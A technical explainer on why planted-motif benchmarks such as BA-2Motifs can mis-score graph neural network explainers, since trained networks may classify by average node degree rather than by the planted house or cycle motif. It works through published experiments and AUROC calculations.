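# When a graph network ignores the planted motif and ground-truth explanations become wrong

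## How planted-motif benchmarks score explanations

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and a GNN might predict whether the molecule is toxic. Recommender systems and code analysis also use GNNs. A trained network's weights give no readable reason for any one prediction. Explainers are methods for trying to supply one. An explainer scores each node or edge for its importance to the prediction, and the user takes the high-scoring part as the reason.

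Testing an explainer is hard because nobody knows the correct scores beforehand. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces an explainer, compares collecting a true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking. Benchmark designers commonly get around this problem by using artificial graphs. They attach a small pattern (the motif) to a random graph (the base graph) and let the motif determine the label. Because they know where they put the motif, they can check whether an explainer highlights it. This check is valid only if the trained network uses the motif to decide, and in several documented cases it does not.

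### Graphs and message passing

The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet at it. Every edge adds one to the degree of each of its two ends, so a graph with $N$ nodes and $E$ edges has an average degree of $2E/N$.

A GNN keeps a state for each node, usually a short list of numbers, and updates all the states layer by layer. In each layer a node collects the states of its neighbours and combines them with its own, a procedure called message passing. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), a type that recurs in the experiments below, does this by addition:

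$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the state of node $v$ after layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number, and MLP is a small ordinary neural network. To classify a whole graph, the network pools the final node states by summing or averaging them, and a last step turns the pooled state into class probabilities.

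If $\epsilon$ is 0, the MLP is left out and every node starts at 1, the first layer gives each node its degree plus one. In a triangle of nodes a, b and c, with a fourth node d attached to c, the states after this layer are 3, 3, 4 and 2. The second layer adds the neighbors' states to each node's own, so a becomes 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, b also becomes 10, c becomes 12 and d becomes 6. Sum pooling then gives 38 and mean pooling gives 9.5.

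In a ring of four nodes, every state is 3 after the first layer and 9 after the second, so the sum is 36 and the mean is 9. After one layer, the states in both graphs sum to 12, because both graphs have four nodes and four edges. The second layer separates them because its output also depends on the neighbours' degrees. In general, a node's state after $L$ layers can depend only on what is within $L$ edges of it.

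### What an explainer returns

Most explainers return a soft mask, a real-valued score for each node or edge. Keeping only the top few scores turns it into a hard mask, a list of the nodes or edges in the explanation. Four explainers recur in the cases below.

GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge to find a small set of edges that is enough to keep the network's original prediction. A simpler method, plain gradients, scores each edge or node feature by the derivative of the network's output or loss with respect to it, so an input counts as important if a slight change in it would change the result a lot. Integrated gradients adds up such derivatives along a path from a blank baseline input to the real one, giving each feature a share of the total change in the output. Class activation mapping (CAM) applies when the network's output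 is a weighted sum with one term per node, and it scores each node by its term.

Explanation methods can rank a graph's nodes quite differently for the same prediction. Choosing between them requires a standard for comparison, and researchers have used the planted motif as that standard since GNNExplainer appeared.

### How BA-2Motifs is built

Ying and colleagues planted their motifs in single large graphs and trained networks to label each node. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to classifying whole graphs with a benchmark named BA-2Motifs. The benchmark is still used. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) included it alongside molecules and sentence graphs.

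The "BA" in BA-2Motifs stands for Barabási and Albert, whose model grows a random graph one node at a time. Each new node links to an existing node, and is more likely to link to one that already has many links, so a few hubs emerge. In BA-2Motifs the base graph has 20 nodes, and because each new node adds one edge, it is a tree with 19 edges. The designers then join one of two five-node motifs to it.

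One motif is the house, a square with a triangle on top. The tip of the roof is r, the two corners under it are a and b, and the two corners on the ground are c and d. The house has six edges: r–a, r–b, a–b, a–c, b–d and c–d. Nodes a and b have degree 3 within the motif, and the other three have degree 2. The other motif is a ring of five nodes and five edges, in which every node has degree 2. The outer edges of the house form the same ring, r–a–c–d–b–r, so the house is the five-node ring with one extra edge, a–b.

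The base, the motif and one joining edge total 26 edges for a house graph and 25 for a cycle graph. The average should be 25.5, and *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) reports 25.48. Software often lists about 51 because it counts each edge once in each direction. Luo and colleagues mention 800 graphs in their text but 1,000 in their table of statistics. The ready-made copy in the PyTorch Geometric library, *torch_geometric.datasets.BA2MotifDataset*, has 1,000, half of each kind. Papers also differ on which class they label 0, which matters only when comparing their tables.

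Every node starts with the same features. In the version Villia and colleagues used, these are ten numbers, each equal to 0.1. A network can therefore base its predictions only on how the nodes connect.

### From a trained network to a score

*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual evaluation as four steps.

1. Choose or generate a benchmark in which each graph comes with a ground-truth mask. For a BA-2Motifs graph, the node version of the mask has a 1 for each of the five motif nodes and a 0 for each of the other twenty.
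2. Train a network on the labels until its test accuracy is high. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a typical case: a three-layer GIN with sum pooling and a starting value of 1 at every node, trained on 800 BA-2Motifs graphs, classified all of the remaining 200 correctly.
3. Run the explainer on the trained network and the test graphs to get a score for each node or edge.
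4. Measure how well the scores match the mask, and average over the graphs.

Training in step two uses the labels but not the mask. The mask is used only in step four, after training has finished, and nothing in between ensures that it matches what the network learned.

The usual measure in step four is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of motif nodes above a threshold against the share of other nodes above it, as the threshold moves. Its area has a simpler reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen motif node has a higher score than a randomly chosen other node, with ties counting half:

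$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,|R|} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \in R} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big)$$

$M$ is the set of motif nodes, $R$ is the set of all other nodes, and $s_i$ is the explainer's score for node $i$. Each bracketed term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

To see it at work, extend the earlier four-node graph by hanging a fifth node e from d, and let the triangle a, b, c be the planted motif. Suppose an explainer returns these scores:

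| Node | In the motif? | Score | Beats d (0.6)? | Beats e (0.2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| b | yes | 0.6 | ½ | 1 |
| c | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| d | no | 0.6 | | |
| e | no | 0.2 | | |

The three motif nodes and two other nodes form six pairs. The explainer ranks the motif node higher in 4.5 of them, counting a tie as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Giving every node the same score would yield 0.5, the chance level. Ranking all three triangle nodes first would yield 1, and ranking them last would yield 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it. A BA-2Motifs graph has 5 × 20 = 100 such pairs, and each contributes up to 0.01 to the AUROC.

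Ying and colleagues scored edges instead of nodes, treating edges inside the motif as the positives, and so did Luo and colleagues. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) compared hard masks by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both masks divided by the number in either. Researchers use these scores to rank explainers. Luo and colleagues reported that their own explainer, PGExplainer, improved AUC, measured against the motif, by up to 24.7% over the best earlier method on graph classification.

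### The premise behind the score

The AUROC here measures plausibility, which *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) defines as the agreement between an explanation and the ground-truth mask. Someone who wants to know why a network made a prediction needs faithfulness instead, which is the agreement between the explanation and the network's actual decision rule. An explanation can have either property without the other.

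The vocabulary is not settled. An online overview of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses "plausibility" only for comparisons with human judgement. It uses "fidelity" for comparisons with synthetic data if the process that generated the data allows only one valid reason for each label. DFKI notes that synthetic datasets do not always meet this condition. The condition is important, and the narrower use of "plausibility" has the advantage of not assuming that it holds.

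Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no mask for it. Researchers have to query the network instead. Agarwal and colleagues keep only the top-scoring part of the input, run the network again and compare the new class probabilities with the old ones through

$$1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A value of 0 means that the prediction survived intact. If the network was 95% sure of "house" on the full graph and drops to 50% on the explanation alone, the measure is about 0.39; if it swings to 95% sure of "cycle", about 0.93.

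This kind of test also has problems. *BAGEL* (2022) points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation, so a good score means little unless the explanation is small. A graph cut down to a few nodes may also be unlike any graph the network was trained on. These problems help explain why scoring against a fixed mask, which gives a clear number, has been so attractive.

Reading that number as evidence of faithfulness requires assuming that the trained network uses the planted motif. Luo and colleagues pass over this assumption in a single sentence, which treats the motifs as ground-truth explanations because they determine the labels. The designers built the dataset that way, but an explainer has to account for the network's output, and the network can reach the same labels by some other route. DFKI states the missing assumption explicitly, which is that accurate predictions imply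 alignment with the intended reason.

The assumption has some basis. Both classes draw their random base graphs from the same model, and the node features are constant. If the motif is the only thing that differs between the classes, a network with perfect accuracy must be responding to its presence in some way. But planting a motif also changes the graph's edge count, degrees and loops, and a network may respond to any of these without recognising the motif's shape.

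Test accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities. If two decision rules give the same label on every graph in the benchmark, networks that follow them will have identical accuracy on both the training and held-out graphs. Holding out more graphs helps only if the generator sometimes produces one on which the rules disagree. DFKI relays the advice to score only graphs that the network classifies correctly and with confidence. This is a sensible guard against badly trained networks, but a network with a perfect shortcut (a decision rule that fits the labels without recognising the motif) passes the filter every time.

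Suppose a benchmark consisted of the two four-node graphs from earlier, with the first labelled "contains a triangle" and the second "no triangle". The two-layer network with sum pooling gave 38 and 36, so a cut-off at 37 classifies both correctly. But the pooled number is only the sum of $(1 + \text{degree})^2$ over the nodes, so the network is not detecting triangles. For a ring of five nodes the sum is 45, and the network wrongly classifies the ring as containing a triangle. The two-graph benchmark would not have revealed this error, and its ground-truth mask would still have listed a, b and c.

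Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer warned in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, that a network may not use the planted evidence. Agarwal and colleagues wrote a year later that if several reasons lead to the correct label and the network has learned a different one from the designers', comparing its explanation with the ground truth is incorrect. Finding out how often this happens in practice takes experiments on trained networks. It is possible on BA-2Motifs, since Fontanesi and colleagues found in 2024 that a graph's average degree is enough to tell every house graph from every cycle graph.

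## A network that classifies by average degree

Every graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes, but cycle graphs have 25 edges and house graphs have 26. The average degree is therefore 2 × 25/25 = 2.00 for every cycle graph and 2 × 26/25 = 2.08 for every house graph, regardless of the random tree's shape. Any cut-off between those two values classifies every graph correctly.

A GNN can apply this rule with one layer and sum pooling. If every node starts at 1 and the layer adds up the neighbours' states, each node ends up with its own degree, and the pooled sum is 50 for a cycle graph and 52 for a house graph. The sum doesn't depend on where the extra edge is, so joining two leaves of the tree in a cycle graph would also raise it to 52, and the network would classify the graph as a house graph.

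The published averages fall slightly short of the expected 25.5 edges. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* and *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) both report 25.48, and Villia and colleagues report 25.49. A mean of 25.48 over 1,000 graphs is about 20 edges short in total. The first of these papers reports exactly 500 graphs in each class, so an uneven split is not the cause. The gap may come from the original data file, because PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.ba2motif_dataset* downloads one ready-made file from the benchmark's designers instead of generating the graphs. None of these sources explains the gap.

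The effect of the 20 missing edges depends on which graphs lack them. A cycle graph with one edge too few has an average degree of 1.92, so the rule still classifies it correctly. A house graph with one edge too few has 25 edges, like a normal cycle graph, so the rule would mislabel it. If all 20 edges were missing from different house graphs, the rule's accuracy would be 98% instead of 100%. Fontanesi and colleagues found average degrees of exactly 2.00 and 2.08 with no exceptions, so the rule separates the classes perfectly on the graphs they used. They may not have used the whole file. *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, a follow-up by Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda with the same two values, lists 960 graphs and gives no reason for the smaller number. Counting the edges of each class in the original file would show which class lacks the 20 edges.

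### The same shortcut in other benchmarks

The 2024 experiment covered three more artificial datasets, each with two classes. In BA2grid, class 1 graphs have a 3×3 grid attached to the random base graph, and class 0 graphs are the base graph alone. In GridHouse, class 1 graphs have both a grid and a house, and class 0 graphs have only one of the two. Only HouseColors has informative node features, which are colours. Its class 1 graphs contain at least one green house, and its class 0 graphs contain at least one blue house.

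Fontanesi and colleagues computed the lowest and highest average degree in each class:

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

In the first three datasets the ranges do not overlap, so a single threshold is a perfect classifier. A short calculation explains why. A tree with $N$ nodes has $N-1$ edges, and every edge beyond that closes a loop. A connected graph with $k$ such extra edges has an average degree of

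$$\frac{2(N-1+k)}{N} = 2 + \frac{2(k-1)}{N}$$

A plain tree has $k=0$, and its average degree is always below 2. Attaching a five-node cycle gives $k=1$ and an average degree of exactly 2. Attaching a house gives $k=2$, and attaching the 3×3 grid, which has 9 nodes and 12 edges, gives $k=4$. For BA2grid, the formula therefore gives $2-2/N$ for class 0 and $2+6/N$ for class 1, so the two classes cannot overlap at any size. For $N$ between 15 and 30, these expressions reproduce the published ranges exactly.

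In GridHouse the gap is only 0.04 wide, and it depends on the sizes of the graphs. A graph with a grid but no house has an average degree of $2+6/N$, and one with both has $2+10/N$. A grid graph of 15 nodes would have an average degree of 2.40, higher than the 2.34 of a class 1 graph of 29 nodes, but the dataset happens to contain no grid graph that small. A network with sum pooling can avoid the problem by summing "degree minus 2" over all the nodes. The sum is $2(k-1)$ at any graph size, which is 2 for a house, 6 for a grid and 10 for both, so a cut-off at 8 always separates the classes. On BA-2Motifs, where $N$ is always 25, this rule is equivalent to the average-degree rule.

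HouseColors has no such shortcut because its label depends on colour. Repainting a green house blue changes the graph's class from 1 to 0 without changing any edges, so node degrees cannot determine the class.

### Why a decision tree with degree counts reaches only 0.82

One published result seems to contradict this. *GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024) introduces a GNN built from decision trees and compares it with simpler baselines. One baseline is an ordinary decision tree that receives the number of nodes of each degree and no other information about how the nodes connect. Its test accuracy on BA-2Motifs was 0.82 ± 0.03. Without the degree counts it was 0.50, and a GIN reached 1.00. Müller and colleagues count BA-2Motifs among the datasets that need more sophisticated reasoning about the graph than degrees allow.

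The degree counts do contain the answer, though. Multiplying each degree by the number of nodes that have it, and adding up, gives the total degree, which is 50 or 52. The difficulty is that a decision tree doesn't add its inputs together. It asks about one count at a time, for instance whether the graph has more than three nodes of degree 3. Three possible BA-2Motifs graphs illustrate the problem:

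| Graph | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 | Total degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, first tree | 11 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| House, first tree | 11 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52 |
| Cycle, second tree | 12 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |

Replacing the cycle with a house turns two nodes of degree 2 into nodes of degree 3 and changes nothing else. But the random trees also differ in how many nodes of degree 2 and degree 3 they have. The third graph, labeled "cycle", has the same number of each as the house graph. A decision tree would have to account for many combinations of these counts to classify every graph correctly, and 1,000 graphs contain too few examples of each combination.

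A linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly with the same counts, because it computes a weighted sum. A GNN with sum pooling also adds up its node states by design. A decision tree given the average degree as a single number would need only one split. The 0.82 therefore reflects Müller and colleagues' choice of baseline classifier and is not evidence that a network must use more than degrees to solve BA-2Motifs.

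### Three networks with perfect accuracy

Trained networks don't necessarily use a shortcut that is available to them. Fontanesi and colleagues trained three architectures on each of the four datasets and used explainers to infer what each network had learned. Two of the architectures, GIN and GraphConv (GC), are convolutional, which here means that every layer has its own trained weights. GC applies one set of weights to a node's own state and another to the sum of its neighbours' states.

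The third architecture, the graph echo state network (GESN), is recursive. It applies the same update again and again until the node states settle:

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \tanh\Big(\bar\Theta\, x_v + \Theta \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

Here $x_v$ holds the node's input features, and $\bar\Theta$ and $\Theta$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the final classifier. $\Theta$ is kept small enough for the states to converge. All states start at zero, so with constant features every node has the same state after one step. After two steps, a node's state depends on its degree. The degrees of its neighbours enter at the third step, but by then $\Theta$ has shrunk their contribution twice, and it shrinks the contribution of more distant nodes even more. Degree is therefore the easiest structural property to read from the final states.

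The researchers split each dataset into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%) with the same class proportions in both. They chose each network's settings by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training set and checking on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The best network of every architecture had an accuracy of 1 on the training, validation and test graphs of every dataset.

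They then ran GNNExplainer, integrated gradients, CAM and a baseline that scores nodes at random on each network. The random baseline had an average AUROC between 0.495 and 0.512 against the motif masks, as expected.

GNNExplainer did little better than the random baseline in most cases. On BA-2Motifs it scored 0.367 for GESN, 0.704 for GIN and 0.843 for GC. Fontanesi and colleagues judged it unreliable and dropped it from the rest of the analysis. That was reasonable, but it meant they never scored GNNExplainer against the degree-based mask they introduced next.

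### Scores against the motif and against high-degree nodes

On HouseColors, integrated gradients and CAM scored between 0.947 and 0.996 against the motif for all three architectures. Fontanesi and colleagues concluded that every network had learned the intended rule. A weaker conclusion is safer, because the label depends on the colour of a house. If green and blue were rare in the base graphs, a network could classify by counting green and blue nodes, and an accurate explanation would still highlight the houses.

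On the other three datasets, GESN scored lower with these two explainers, from 0.696 to 0.808, while GIN and GC scored from 0.823 to 1.0. The researchers examined the explanations by hand, found the average-degree rule, and built a second mask to represent it by marking the nodes that pull the average above 2. In the 2024 paper, these are nodes with a degree greater than 3, but in the group's later papers they are nodes with a degree of 3 or more. The later definition fits the reasoning better, because a node of degree 3 already raises an average of 2.

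The table gives the score of each explanation against both masks, with the higher of each pair in bold.

| Dataset | Network | Integrated gradients: motif | Integrated gradients: degree | CAM: motif | CAM: degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GESN | 0.776 | **1.0** | 0.769 | **1.0** |
| BA-2Motifs | GIN | **1.0** | 0.412 | **0.911** | 0.812 |
| BA-2Motifs | GC | 0.893 | **0.958** | 0.843 | **0.965** |
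| BA2grid | GESN | 0.808 | **1.0** | 0.806 | **1.0** |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.863 | **1.0** | **0.954** | 0.822 |
| BA2grid | GC | 0.904 | **0.952** | **1.0** | 0.731 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.777 | **0.987** | 0.696 | **1.0** |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.834 | **1.0** | **0.903** | 0.847 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.823 | **1.0** | **0.953** | 0.9 |

Changing the mask raises GESN's score on BA-2Motifs from 0.776 and 0.769 to 1.0 with the two explainers, and the other two datasets show the same pattern. GIN's score on BA-2Motifs moves in the opposite direction, falling with integrated gradients from 1.0 to 0.412, which is below chance. Its explanations rank all five motif nodes first and tend to place high-degree nodes below the rest.

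If GESN does classify by degree, integrated gradients explained both networks correctly, even though its motif scores were perfect on GIN and poor on GESN. Someone who had only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the method works poorly on GESN. Scoring explanations against a motif the network doesn't use can also rank a wrong explanation above a right one.

Ranking nodes by degree alone scores well above 0.5 against the motif. Every motif node has a degree of at least 2, so it ranks above the leaves, which have a degree of 1 and make up most of a Barabási–Albert tree. An exact explanation of a network that classifies by average degree can therefore score about 0.77, and readers may mistake it for a slightly noisy explanation of a network that recognises houses.

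### Problems with the inference

Fontanesi and colleagues take these scores as experimental proof that recursive and convolutional networks learned different rules. The case is good for GESN, but the general claim has several weak points.

The researchers chose the second mask after looking at the explanations it was meant to account for. A mask fitted this way tends to score well. In its favour, the mask follows from a rule that does separate the classes, and the same definition worked on three datasets. Still, the experiment would have been stronger if they had fixed the mask on one dataset and tested it on the others.

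The mask also suits only one of the two classes. A high-degree node is evidence for class 1, so in a cycle graph, which belongs to class 0, the mask marks the nodes that are evidence against the network's prediction. GESN's average of 1.0 therefore implies that either the explainers always measured support for class 1 or the average left out the class 0 graphs. The paper does not specify which.

Integrated gradients raises a separate doubt. Take a network with one layer that adds each node's value to those of its neighbours and then sums over the graph. Its output is

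$$\sum_v \Big(x_v + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} x_u\Big) = \sum_v (1+d_v)\,x_v$$

where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$. The derivative with respect to $x_v$ is $1+d_v$, because a node with many neighbours feeds into many states. Integrated gradients multiplies such derivatives by the difference between the input and the baseline, and when all nodes have the same features this difference is the same everywhere. The explainer may thus favour high-degree nodes even in a deeper network that uses a different rule.

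Fontanesi and colleagues raise this possibility, and the table supports it. For GIN and GC on BA2grid and GridHouse, integrated gradients fits the degree mask better and CAM fits the motif better in all four cases. Both methods explain the same trained network in each case, so at least one must be misleading about the network's rule. Trained weights can evidently outweigh the tendency of integrated gradients to fit the degree mask, since it scored only 0.412 against that mask for GIN on BA-2Motifs.

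Even without integrated gradients, the results for GC on BA-2Motifs contradict the paper's summary that GIN and GC prefer the motif. With both remaining explainers, GC scores higher on the degree mask than on the motif, by 0.958 to 0.893 and by 0.965 to 0.843. By the paper's own criterion, this convolutional network had learned the degree rule.

A circularity underlies these problems. Inferring a network's rule from an explanation requires assuming that the explainer is faithful, which can't be tested without knowing the rule. The 2024 experiment uses explanations to infer the rule, but nobody had validated the explainers on these networks.

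### One-layer networks as a check

The group's follow-up study contains a way out, although its authors did not design it for this purpose. Fontanesi and colleagues used only CAM this time and varied the number of layers in the convolutional networks from one to five. They added a fourth architecture, principal neighbourhood aggregation (PNA), which scales incoming messages by a factor that depends on the node's degree. They kept every network whose average cross-validation accuracy exceeded 90% and scored its explanations against both masks. On BA-2Motifs the averages were as follows, with the motif score first and the degree score second:

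| Network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.61 |
| GC | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.67 |
| PNA | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.97 |

The first column is the useful one because it includes networks whose kind of rule we know without any explainer. When all nodes start with the same features, a node's state after one layer can depend only on its degree. A one-layer GIN or GC therefore cannot recognise a house, and if it classifies the graphs correctly, it must be using degrees in some way. For these networks, CAM scores 0.78 against the motif and 1.00 against the degree mask. GESN has the same scores in this study and almost the same scores in the first one. This is better evidence that GESN uses degrees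 than the original comparison of masks, because it checks CAM on networks that can only use degrees.

Network depth is a likely explanation for the odd GC result. In the follow-up, a two-layer GC averages 0.83 and 0.96, close to the 0.843 and 0.965 that CAM gave in the first experiment, but with three layers the order reverses. The 2024 paper does not report how many layers its networks had, but if cross-validation selected a two-layer GC for BA-2Motifs, the two experiments would agree. The broad division between recursive and convolutional networks would then need a qualification, because a shallow convolutional network can be biased toward the degree rule, and PNA, which is also convolutional, is biased toward it at every depth.

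The overall size of the learned weights matters as well as depth. Fontanesi and colleagues found that, among two-layer GINs on BA-2Motifs, networks with small weights matched the degree mask better, while those with large weights matched the motif better. Two research teams could thus train the same architecture on the same dataset to similar accuracy and end up with networks that need different masks. The size of the weights made no such difference in one-layer GINs, as one would expect if they can use only degree.

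There is no comparable guarantee for deeper networks. A motif score of 0.95 suggests that the network's evidence is inside the motif, but the base graph is a tree, so every loop is inside the motif too. A network that responded to loops in general might get the same score as one that recognised houses. Telling them apart requires altered graphs on which the two rules produce different classifications.

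### Katz centrality and the Fiedler vector

Two studies from 2025 replace the hand-made masks with standard measures from network science. In *Analyzing Explanations of Deep Graph Networks Through Node Centrality and Connectivity*, Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) compared the explanations of recursive and convolutional networks with two such measures, one local and one global.

The local measure is Katz centrality, which counts the walks that start at a node and gives longer walks less weight:

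$$K(v) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \alpha^k\, W_k(v)$$

$W_k(v)$ is the number of $k$-step walks from node $v$, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The number of one-step walks is the node's degree, so when $\alpha$ is small, Katz centrality is close to a multiple of the degree, but slightly higher for nodes with well-connected neighbours.

The Fiedler vector is the global measure. It gives each node a number $f_v$ so that neighbours receive similar values. Among all assignments whose values sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1, it makes

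$$\sum_{(u,v) \in E} (f_u - f_v)^2$$

as small as possible, where $E$ is the set of edges. The signs of the values divide the graph into two parts with few edges between them. A planted motif hangs from the base graph by one edge, so its nodes tend to receive similar values. An explanation that follows the Fiedler vector thus treats groups of nodes as units, whereas one that follows Katz centrality picks out individual hubs.

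In *Exposing Inductive Biases of Deep Graph Networks through Explainable AI*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda computed the Pearson correlation between a network's explanation scores and each measure, and averaged it over graphs. They used CAM because they had found its explanations more stable than those of GNNExplainer or integrated gradients. The scores of recursive networks aligned better with Katz centrality, and those of convolutional networks with the Fiedler vector.

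This answers part of the objection to the second mask, because both measures existed long before these benchmarks and neither involves a cut-off chosen after seeing the explanations. The result still depends on CAM, and a correlation with Katz centrality cannot distinguish a network that uses the average degree from one that, say, counts hubs.

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging XAI and Spectral Analysis to Investigate the Inductive Biases*, extended the comparison from two measures to a scale of frequencies. Any set of node scores is a sum of patterns, much as a sound is a sum of tones. Low-frequency patterns change slowly between neighbouring nodes, and high-frequency patterns change sharply. On the artificial benchmarks, Katz centrality was at the high end of the scale and the Fiedler vector at the low end. Networks whose explanations were mostly high-frequency relied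 on local connectivity, and those with low-frequency explanations recognised larger structures.

On real chemical datasets, the architectures' explanations occupied different regions of a continuum between the extremes rather than forming two groups. If the rules that networks learn on molecules also vary gradually, adding a degree mask alongside the motif mask will not be enough for those datasets, because some networks will follow rules that neither mask describes.

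## How a faithful explanation can score below an unfaithful one

Researchers had to infer the rules of GESN, GIN and the other trained networks, so there is always some doubt about what a correct explanation of them would be. A network written by hand removes that doubt. For example, the one-layer network with sum pooling that adds up all the degrees in a graph can be set to output "house" if the total is above 51. It makes no errors on BA-2Motifs, where the total is either 52 or 50. Monti et al. (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, also test explainers on white-box classifiers, whose rules the tester already knows.

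### Counting the pairs in one house graph

Take a house graph with the following degrees:

| Part of the graph | Degrees | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 house nodes | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 13 |
| 20 base nodes | 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and twelve 1s | 39 |

Three house nodes have degree 3, but one of them would have degree 2 without the joining edge. The total is 52, so the network outputs "house".

Each node contributes its degree to this total. CAM would return these degrees, since it scores a node by its term in the final sum. Deleting nodes one at a time gives the same ranking, because each deletion removes the node's own degree and lowers each neighbour's by one, which reduces the total by twice the node's degree. An explainer that scores each node by its degree is therefore faithful on either definition.

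Its AUROC against the house comes from 5 × 20 = 100 pairs:

| Degree of house node | Number of such nodes | Base nodes ranked lower | Base nodes tied | Points per node | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 16 | 48 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 13.5 | 27 |

The sum is 75 out of 100, so the faithful explanation scores 0.75, close to CAM's score for GESN. It loses points mainly because the base nodes with degrees 6, 5 and 4 rank above the whole house, as they should for this network.

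The problem is worse when the explainer scores edges. Every edge adds 1 to the degree of each of its ends, so each of the 26 edges contributes exactly 2 to the total, and a faithful explainer gives them all the same score. The 6 house edges and 20 other edges form 120 pairs, all of them tied, so the AUROC is 60/120 = 0.5. Random scores would get the same AUROC on average, even though this explanation is exact.

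A procedure can find the house without using the trained network, by repeatedly deleting all nodes of degree 1 until none remain. Because the base graph is a tree, this removes all of it and leaves the five house nodes. Marking either those nodes or the edges between them gives an AUROC of 1.0. The procedure would return the same house for a network that classified every graph as "house". PageRank, a standard measure of a node's importance that also ignores the trained network, does well on some node-labelling benchmarks.

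Less extreme errors can also raise the AUROC. Suppose an explainer reports every degree correctly, except that it scores the three largest hubs 0. It misses 15 of the 52 units in the total, yet each house node of degree 3 now gets 19 points and each one of degree 2 gets 16.5, so the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

The faithful explainer does even worse on the matching cycle graph. Without the extra edge, the motif's degrees are 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and the total is 50. The network predicts "cycle" because the total is low, so the leaves support this prediction most. An explainer that ranks nodes by their support for the predicted class puts the twelve leaves first, and its AUROC against the cycle is 0.30, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

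### The argument premise by premise

The example is an instance of a general argument with five premises:

1. The benchmark's designers fix the mask when they generate a graph, so the mask is the same for every network.
2. An explainer's score depends only on its output and the mask.
3. A faithful explanation depends on the network's decision rule.
4. Some network with perfect accuracy has a decision rule whose faithful explanation does not rank every motif node above every other node.
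5. Some procedure marks the motif without consulting the network.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 imply that the procedure scores 1.0 whatever the network does. Premises 3 and 4 imply that, for at least one accurate network, the faithful explanation scores less than 1.0. For that network, the benchmark therefore wrongly ranks the procedure's explanation above the faithful one.

Premises 1 and 2 describe how the benchmark works, and premise 3 follows from the definition of faithfulness. Leaf deletion establishes premise 5 for BA-2Motifs. The handwritten network shows only that premise 4 can hold. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how often training produces such networks. Training does produce some, since the one-layer networks that Fontanesi and colleagues trained can only use degrees.

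The argument does not imply that a less faithful explanation always scores higher. Let $s^*$ be the score of an exact explanation of a given network, and $s$ the score of a less faithful one.

- If $s > s^*$, the ranking reverses. In the house graph, where $s^* = 0.75$, this happens with leaf deletion (1.0) and with the explainer that misses the hubs (0.90).
- If $s = s^*$, the benchmark cannot separate them. The same is true in practice when the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.
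- If $s < s^*$, the ranking survives. Random node scores average 0.5 and still lose to the exact explanation.

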